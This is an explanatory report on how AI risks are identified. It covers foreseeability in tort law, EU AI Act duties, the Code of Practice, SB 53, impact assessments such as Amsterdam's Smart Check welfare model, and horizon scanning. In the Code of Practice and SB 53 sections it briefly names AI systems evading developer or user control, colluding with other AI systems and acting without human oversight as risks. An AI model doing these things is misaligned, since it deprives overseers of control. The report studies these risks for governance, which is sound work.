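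Checking each entry of the other framework in turn makes gaps easier to find. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did this with NIST's twelve generative AI risks and found that their taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially. They declared most of the remaining risk, intellectual property, a gap because copyright and patent questions are beyond what a system audit can measure. A user who sees that gap knows to consult another framework, whereas linking the risk to a loosely related category could have hidden it.

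Users also need to know which versions a crosswalk compares. NIST's table for the AI Act dates from January 2023 and refers to the proposed law. The EU adopted the final text in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, so the bank's lawyers would have to check each link against the current Act before using it.

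## Reasonable foreseeability: which risks must be identified

A crosswalk can lead a bank to the right article of the AI Act, but its lawyers still have to work out which risks the article requires the bank to look for. No developer could find every risk, so legislators and courts usually limit the duty to reasonably foreseeable risks, meaning those that a careful actor in that position should have anticipated, given what it could have known at the time. The phrase does not specify who has to foresee the risk, when, in how much detail, or how likely the harm has to be.

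### How courts apply the standard

In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were at work, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The wharf's owners sued the ship's charterer for negligence and lost in 1961 before the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for such cases. The charterer should have foreseen that oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge had found that it could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, and fire was a different kind of damage.

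Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went inside, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a developer who should have expected its chatbot to recommend overdoses could not escape liability just because one overdose came from a misread photograph of a label.

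Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes its type. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a factory worker burned by molten liquid. A cover had fallen into the vat, and a splash was foreseeable, but the burns came from an unexpected chemical eruption shortly afterwards. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the type of harm is "false information", almost everything a chatbot gets wrong is foreseeable, and if it is "ibuprofen overdose after a unit error", hardly anything is. A more sensible level is "poisoning by a wrong dose", which is also the level at which a tester can act.

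In 1966 the Privy Council considered how probable a harm must be, when the owners of ships damaged in the same harbour fire brought their own claim. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known the oil could burn, though only in rare conditions. That was enough for liability, because a reasonable person would not have dismissed the risk as far-fetched and there was no good reason to let the oil escape. The court found the fire foreseeable, although it had been found unforeseeable in the earlier case. The wharf's owners, who brought that case, had little reason to argue that fire was likely, since their own welding would then have looked careless.

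Courts ask what a competent person in the defendant's role would have realised, so they would compare a chatbot's developer with other developers, not with parents. They also judge foreseeability by what was known at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients paralysed in 1947 by an anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not negligent, because the danger was not generally known then. A textbook warned of it in 1951, and a hospital that took no precautions after that would have had a much weaker defence.

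### What the AI Act asks providers to find

The AI Act applies the reasonable foreseeability standard to companies that provide high-risk systems. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must then evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any others that emerge from monitoring after release. It therefore has to look for risks from misuse too, even though the duty to identify risks literally covers only intended use, because it can't evaluate a risk it hasn't identified.

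The European Commission's *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For a dosing assistant designed for nurses on a children's ward, this could include a nurse entering a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or using the assistant for an adult. It could also include a scheduling agent that queries the assistant automatically and passes on its answers unchecked.

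Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A bank's scoring model may contribute to job losses among loan officers, but its provider can do little to prevent those losses through design. This limit is an awkward way to decide which risks a provider must identify, because the provider usually has to find a risk before it can tell whether design would help. The deployer may have to look for some of the risks that Article 9 excludes, for instance in a fundamental rights impact assessment.

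The Act sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as reasonably foreseeable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the requirements to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. This fits the second *Wagon Mound* decision, in which a small chance of a serious fire was enough.

None of this is binding yet for most providers, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

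### How the Code of Practice identifies systemic risks

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, which EU law defines as large-scale risks specific to those models. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance in another way.

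Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give signatories two routes to a list of systemic risks, and signatories must use both. The first is an open search:

1. The provider lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on general evidence, information about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office.
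2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk. The sources include capabilities such as long-term planning, tendencies such as colluding with other AI systems, and circumstances such as the number of users.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The second route is a list of four risks that, as CSET notes, providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider then writes scenarios of how each risk found by either route could arise.

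The open search starts broad. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to consider mental health, discrimination, concentration of power, non-consensual intimate images and even non-human welfare. General evidence can come from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels or interviews with members of the public. A provider that followed these steps would struggle to argue that it had never come across a well-documented risk.

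The third step removes many of the risks identified in the first, because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Wrong dosing advice for children's medicine is a risk to public health, and a popular chatbot could spread it widely. But weaker models also get doses wrong, probably more often, so a provider could reasonably leave this risk off its final list. The Code's thorough search may therefore do little to address some of the harms users are most likely to encounter.

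### Which risks should a law name?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on a fixed list. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Smaller incidents that only pass these thresholds when added together do not qualify. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

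The European list was contentious from the start. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) criticised the six risks in the first draft of the Code as too narrow a set. It objected that they followed the largest developers' own safety frameworks and included remote and speculative dangers. Hugging Face expected most large-scale harm to be unintentional and to come from companies that deploy immature systems widely. Its examples included faulty AI-written code that causes a global computer outage, and a model that badly summarises the case histories officials use to assign benefits.

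| Risk | First draft of the Code, 2024 | Final Code, 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Named | Named | Named, for expert-level help with weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named, if the model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Named | Not named |
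| Automated AI research | Named | A possible source of risk | Not named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | An example for the open search | Not named |

The final Code met one of these objections. Hugging Face had argued that automated AI research was at most a factor behind other risks, and the Code treats it that way. But the Code no longer includes discrimination among the named risks, though Hugging Face considered it better grounded than most of the list, and it mentions major accidents only as an example for the open search.

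The chairs of the drafting groups, however, say they wrote the chapter for about five to fifteen providers, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they worried that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

The chairs read the Act more accurately, because its definition excludes risks that ordinary models pose equally. Hugging Face is more convincing about what such a list leaves out, although it hosts models from many small developers and so also had an interest in lighter duties. It described weapons risks as remote in December 2024, and that description cannot be relied on for later models. A fixed list ensures that nobody skips the gravest risks, but it leaves the more common ones to other laws.

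### Defects that nobody could have discovered

One such law is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence, and member states may exclude it in some circumstances.

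The defence is narrower than the negligence standard because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer or its competitors knew. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria. A European manufacturer might reasonably have no access to it. A developer could hardly make the same argument about wrong doses, since it can look up the subject in minutes and sample its own chatbot's answers. A developer that keeps updating a chatbot also keeps control of it, and so may have to keep up with new knowledge long after the first release.

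### Foreseeability in the chatbot injury suits

American courts have begun to consider the question in lawsuits over young people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used Character.AI, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, accepting for that ruling that releasing the chatbot could have created a foreseeable risk of harm. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the companies should have foreseen the death.

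The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm partly to "unforeseeable use" of its product.

Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, this type of harm would be difficult to call unforeseeable. Self-harm is a standard category in safety benchmarks such as AILuminate, and a filter for it is evidence that the developer had considered it. Foreseeability alone does not make a developer liable, so OpenAI's stronger arguments probably concern causation and whether its safeguards were reasonable.

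### Does an entry in a public list make a risk foreseeable?

If a textbook could put every hospital on notice in 1951, a public risk repository might do the same for every AI developer now. The MIT repository is free and searchable, so a developer who has never opened it has put the people its product might hurt at risk to save a few hours. Signatories of the Code have even less excuse for not knowing about a risk, because the Code recommends literature reviews and incident databases as sources.

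But the repository has 1,725 entries and does not record how likely any of them is. If each entry counted as notice, nearly every harm would be foreseeable, because a lawyer could search the list after an accident and find something that fits. The standard would no longer separate careless developers from unlucky ones. Some entries are also too vague to tell anyone what to test. A small company that adapts an existing model could spend its whole safety budget on writing reasons for ignoring irrelevant entries.

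The second set of arguments is stronger against automatic notice, but it does not justify ignoring the lists. An entry should count as evidence that a risk was foreseeable, and it should carry more weight if it is specific, describes harm that has already happened, and closely matches the product. An entry on chatbots that give parents doses in the wrong unit should oblige the developer of a health chatbot to test for this or explain why it did not, while a speculative entry about AI in general should require much less. A large provider can also reasonably be expected to search more widely for risks than a start-up.

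A list of risks matters more for the development-risk defence, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. But an entry about chatbots in general does not prove that anyone could have discovered a fault in a particular chatbot, because someone must also have had a way to test for it.

### Does liability reward not looking?

A developer that searches for risks creates records that an injured person's lawyer may later use to show that the developer knew of the danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed safety commitments may expose companies to liability, but they see this as the accountability such commitments should provide. SB 53 adds to the problem because a company can lower its chance of violating its own framework by promising less in it.

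The law partly removes this incentive by holding developers to what they should have known. A company that avoids the literature on wrong doses gains nothing in court if a careful competitor would have read it. The Code also encourages openness by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The incentive not to look for risks is hardest to remove for risks that nobody has found yet. If no published work mentions a risk and no competitor tests for it, a company can argue that the risk was unforeseeable, but it loses that argument and has to act if it looks for the risk and finds it. Legislators could correct this by making the search a duty, as the Code does for its signatories, or by limiting the use in court of records from a search made in good faith. The second option could deprive injured people of their best evidence.

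### What companies write down

AI companies' published frameworks are weakest at identifying unknown risks, where this incentive is strongest. In a study by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, all twelve companies scored between 0 and 10% in this area. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned tests for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. Scores for risk identification as a whole ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%.

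Nine of the twelve companies tracked only two to four areas of risk, mostly from the four that the Code names. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Most companies did not explain their omissions, but Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because research on them was methodologically immature. Outsiders can at least examine that reason, even if they disagree with it. Meta and xAI scored highest for describing how harm could come about, at 41% and 31%. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

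These results do not show that the companies are breaking the law. Stelling and colleagues did not measure the frameworks against the Code, and they gave no credit for work described outside them. Anthropic, for instance, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its framework did not commit the company to continuing that work. The version of Anthropic's framework they scored dates from May 2025 and has since been replaced. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. The study checks only whether procedures are described, so a framework with badly designed procedures can still score well.

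Companies that mainly use AI are also vague about its risks. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by British listed companies, which must by law describe their principal risks. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports explained how a problem could arise and gave details such as the controls in place, the systems involved or a checkable target. Most reports that mentioned AI risk only named an area, such as regulation, without explaining what could go wrong or what the company was doing about it.

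The figure of 4.3% is approximate and may be too low. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its risk passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and several general ones was rated as general. They checked the model against 474 passages, all from large companies and labelled by one person. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it marked as risk were about risk, but it was much less reliable at classifying passages by kind of risk.

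Annual reports are also written for shareholders, so they focus on risks to the company. The most commonly reported AI risk in 2025 was competition, which appeared in 27.4% of reports, while effects on workers appeared in 8.5%. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that some companies may be deliberately vague to avoid liability or worrying investors, while others may lack the expertise to be specific. Readers cannot tell from the reports which explanation is right, because a company that has never examined its AI systems may publish the same sentence as one that keeps its findings private.

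## Impact assessments and the knowledge of affected people

An impact assessment covers what a planned system might do to people. The assessor starts from one use in one setting, lists everyone it affects, and works out what a correct or mistaken output would mean for each. For a dosing assistant on a children's ward, the list would include nurses, patients, and the parents who continue the treatment at home and may never learn that software suggested the dose. Someone who only tests the model could easily overlook the parents, because they never type anything into it.

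The result of an impact assessment depends on how well the assessor knows the lives of the people affected. Governments and standards bodies supply questions to help assessors, and some assessors also ask the affected people themselves.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), those that have done so include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Departments fill in an online form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version of the form had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

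| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the system's risk score drops by 15%. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels: little or no impact (up to 25%), moderate (26–50%), high (51–75%) or very high (above 75%). A system with 90 of the 169 risk points scores 53%, which is high, but the deduction lowers its score to 45%, which is moderate. The level determines, among other things, what kind of peer review the department needs and how much people must be involved in the decisions.

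The scoring has two weaknesses as a way of finding risks. First, a department that does not know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk lowers the estimated impact. If two departments plan the same system and only one has discovered that it would disadvantage disabled applicants, that department gets the higher score. Second, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87%, and claim the deduction. Separate guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends including affected groups in consultations on peer review at every level except the lowest, but only "where possible".

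### What Article 27 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It applies to deployers, whereas the duty in Article 9 to manage risks falls on providers. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer has to describe:

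- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the EU's AI Office. The assessment does not produce a score, and the deployer does not have to choose the risks from a list. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but a provider in another country may not know which residents of a particular town would struggle with the system.

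Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), these duties start on 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is generally 2 August 2030. Article 27 does not oblige a deployer to speak to the people it lists. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests involving their representatives where appropriate.

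### Room for a risk that is not on the form

Two other methods are less prescriptive. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Its four parts are an analysis of the context, a process for engaging stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

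| Method | Status | Form | Room for an unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Mandatory for federal departments | Weighted questions | Little, since the score depends on the listed questions |
| Article 27 | Mandatory for some deployers from December 2027 | Six required contents | Yes, under specific risks of harm |
| HUDERIA | Non-binding | Staged process with stakeholder engagement | Yes, and affected people can raise it |
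| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | Guidance with an adaptable template | Yes, if the assessor thinks of it |

Fixed questions at least make every department consider the same basic subjects. An open heading is better for unusual risks, but only if the assessor can think of them.

### What assessors overlook

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. The interviewees worked in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

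They rarely thought of the rights most closely connected to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment the right to engage in work, and nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the AI Act's duties applied, so practice may improve. But an open question about "specific risks" would probably not have led these interviewees to name those rights. Some of them asked for templates. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, already takes public authorities through the assessment in five phases.

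A recent change to Article 27 lets deployers meet part of the duty by including or cross-referencing sections of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work on privacy, the subject they already cover best, but it could also reinforce the old habit of assessing little else.

It is harder to find out whether assessments change the design of a system. Canadian departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the final results, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions. One published example, the Government of Canada's 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, lists the duties that followed from the score. The department had to publish a plain-language description, but it needed no extra training or special approval to operate the system. Readers cannot tell from the document what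 the department would have built without the assessment.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam released enough information about one abandoned system for outsiders to follow what each kind of assessment found. Caseworkers in the city flag welfare applications that look suspicious. Investigators can then demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more genuine errors. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits.

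The city assessed the model thoroughly. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights, among others. The entry predicted that the model would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and would lead to fewer needless investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

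City staff presented the model in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The staff explained the variables and answered questions, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. They also objected to the lack of democratic control and to processing so much personal data to find so few irregularities. They estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would be 48 of the nearly 1,600 that later went through the model.

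The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. When it tested the model that May, applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Its data scientists corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave different past cases during training. In the live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

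The city reports on its platform that the model seemed to outperform the old method in the pilot and produced fewer false alarms, whereas Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and hardly any improvement in accuracy. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it publishes its data and code. Lighthouse also points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two side by side. But Lighthouse's figures came from tests that the city ran for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

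In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

| Problem | Who found it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Age used as a sign of fraud | Participation Council, before the tests | Removed the variable |
| Data on every applicant used to find a few cases of fraud | Participation Council, before the tests | Continued |
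| Bias against people with a non-Western nationality | City's own test in 2022 | Retrained the model |
| Caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch citizens | City's own test | Went back to caseworkers when the pilot ended |
| The model's bias against women and Dutch citizens | City's evaluation of the pilot | Ended the project |
| The model's bias against parents | Lighthouse Reports, after the pilot | Had not tested for it |

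Neither the council nor the testers could have replaced the other. Council members could see without statistics that the plan was out of proportion to the problem, but discussion would not have revealed that retraining could reverse the bias. Lighthouse Reports also suspects a technical fault that members could not have been expected to notice. The model's threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants.

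The city chose which groups to test for bias and left out parents, which was its clearest missed opportunity. Correcting the bias by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The council would have been an obvious place to ask which groups to check, because one member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped to found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

Officials also had to decide which errors counted as unfair. They compared the number of people wrongly flagged in each group with the size of the whole group:

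false positive share = wrongly flagged applicants / all applicants in the group

For the first model this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. They could instead have compared it with the number flagged:

false discovery rate = wrongly flagged applicants / all flagged applicants in the group

On that measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, at 39.6% against 33.3%. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a sensible reason, but it depended on a judgement about how much an investigation hurts, which people who had been investigated were better placed to make.

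### Why ask the people affected?

Asking affected people helps identify risks only if they know something the developers do not, can express it, and can get someone to act on it.

The evidence for the first condition is good. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to a system that three expert bodies had approved. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people of varied backgrounds to imagine future uses of AI and what could go wrong. The participants named harms that complemented those experts had identified, such as a loss of trust in AI and in institutions. They also considered the harm of not developing a use, which a list of AI risks would normally leave out.

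Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger (2024) had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write short scenarios about generative AI in the news, then compared the harms each group described. Because a scenario shows how a harm might unfold, it gives an assessor more detail than a checklist item such as "misinformation".

Both studies asked people to imagine the future, and the harms they imagined may have come from films or headlines. The studies are therefore weaker evidence about any particular system than testimony from people who already live with the process it would change. These people may also reject a remedy that designers take for granted. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their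 basic opposition.

The second condition is harder to meet, because people cannot comment on a system they have never heard of. openresearch.amsterdam reports that when a small group of Amsterdam residents discussed the city's algorithms, most knew little about them. Its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* compares ways to address this. A panel that meets for months can learn how a system works, but it takes a lot of time and involves few people. An online survey reaches many people but goes less deep. Interviewers who go to parks and community centres can meet residents who would never volunteer, but this is hard to do on a large scale.

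The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2025) also lists representativeness and informed participation among the persistent difficulties. Smart Check shows that participation can still be useful despite them. After staff explained the variables, people without technical training identified one that the developers agreed to remove.

The third condition was only partly met. The city acted on the council's criticism of particular variables but not on its main conclusion. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, since a national algorithm had helped produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Still, de Koning had a point, because a council that rejects a system's purpose may have little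 interest in helping to improve it. Officials then have to find its detailed faults another way.

The council's advice also left the existing problem in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were biased too. Van der Vliet answered that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. An assessment that started with the applicants rather than the model would have examined both the model and the old process.

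### Consultation without power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn that organisations can use participation to make a project look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate through work whenever they label data for a company, often without knowing it. In a consultation, they give their views on a plan that somebody else controls. Participation as justice needs a lasting relationship in which they share that control. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues add that an organisation can invite people to take part while keeping the power to decide. One of their more hopeful cases is a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of its language and kept control of the data.

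Amsterdam's own account supports this criticism. On its platform, the city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. Yet the project continued for 20 months after the council advised ending it, and the alderman stopped it only when the pilot produced evidence of bias. The council's advice may have made later criticism easier, but the city treated it as feedback on the design rather than a reason to stop.

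Bad consultation can be improved, for example by paying participants, involving them before the plan is fixed, and publishing a reasoned answer to their advice. These steps would help, but they leave open who decides. Affected people can help find risks without having a veto, as long as they can put a risk on the record and oblige someone to answer it. A veto matters when deciding whether to accept the risk.

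Even the right to advise can be taken away. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the alderman ended the project. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which sets the rules for the council's successor, requires the city executive to weigh any advice that arrives on time and to help members understand policy questions. But the executive also appoints the members, and former members of the old council may not join. The stated purpose of this ban is to give other people a turn, but it also excludes everybody who learned to question an algorithm by examining Smart Check.

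The new body has six weeks to answer a request for advice, which can be extended once by up to four weeks. The old council spent about six months on Smart Check. Future members could still offer unsolicited advice earlier, as long as they knew about the system.

### Can a language model stand in for them?

Consultation is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to simulate it. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, tried this on three uses of AI: a medical assistant that decides whether someone needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle, and a fraud detector that blocks bank transactions. For each use, GPT-4o listed up to nine kinds of stakeholder, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers then described the system from each stakeholder's position in several wordings. A language model chose the relevant risks from IBM's Risk Atlas, and the researchers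 kept a risk for a stakeholder only if the model chose it under every wording for which it chose any risks.

They recorded a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk.

| Use | Stakeholders | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (about 66%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

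Yadav and colleagues conclude that a stakeholder's position strongly affects which risks they perceive. Their numbers support this only weakly, because the strict rule can create conflicts by itself. If the model names biased data as a risk for patients under every wording, and for surgeons under all but one, the method records a disagreement between the two groups, although the only cause may be a change in punctuation. The experiments also compare the simulated stakeholders only with one another, not with real surgeons or patients, so they cannot show whether either group would recognise the views attributed to it.

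The fixed list is a more serious limitation for identifying new risks, because the simulated patient can choose only from risks that IBM has already named. Yadav and colleagues note that the method would work with other taxonomies, but those would also restrict the patient to risks that someone has already named. A model writing freely could describe risks outside the list, although the workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated this way scored low for originality.

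A simulated benefit recipient would also never have waited for a delayed payment, and would have no standing to complain when officials ignored its advice. If the city had used one for Smart Check, it might well have received a reasonable list of concerns about bias and privacy that its impact assessments already covered. Simulation looks more useful before a consultation, for deciding whom to invite. If the city had asked a model who might suffer from a welfare algorithm, the answer could plausibly have included full-time parents. The city could then have invited some and tested for the bias it missed.

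## Horizon scanning and foresight

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of future risks. Unlike impact assessments, which start from a system that somebody already plans to use, it also covers systems that nobody has built yet. Governments did it long before they worried about AI. By 2016, every UK government department did some form of it, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016).

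### Signals, forecasts and scenarios

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of change. For example, a pharmacist might remark on an online forum that parents have almost stopped ringing to check their children's doses. The parents may be asking chatbots instead, or the pharmacy may have changed its phone number. Horizon scanners collect many such signals and work out which deserve attention.

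The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) distinguishes scanning, which gathers intelligence about the future, from scenarios, which describe what the future might be like. Forecasters, by contrast, estimate the chance or size of a defined outcome. Civil Service Quarterly recommends forecasts for the short term, because statistical methods become less useful further ahead.

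| Method | What it produces | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan | A list of emerging issues, with the evidence for each | Families may be losing the habit of checking doses with a pharmacist |
| Forecast | A number for a defined outcome by a set date | A 20% chance that overdoses among small children double by 2030 |
| Scenario | A story about how several changes could combine | By 2030 pharmacies have closed their phone lines, and a faulty update to a popular chatbot goes unnoticed over a holiday weekend |

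### One signal from start to finish

A health ministry running a scan would first set its scope. For example, it might look for ways that changes in how families get medical advice could endanger children within ten years. If the scope were instead "faults in medical chatbots", the scan would exclude a pharmacist's remark that did not mention a chatbot.

The ministry then chooses its sources. The European Environment Agency's *Horizon Scanning Guide* (2021) lists social media, blogs, forums and even art as sources. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* recommends monitoring several domains, such as politics, economics and technology, so that analysts read beyond their own field. When an analyst collects the remark, she records where it came from, what seems to be changing and why it could matter.

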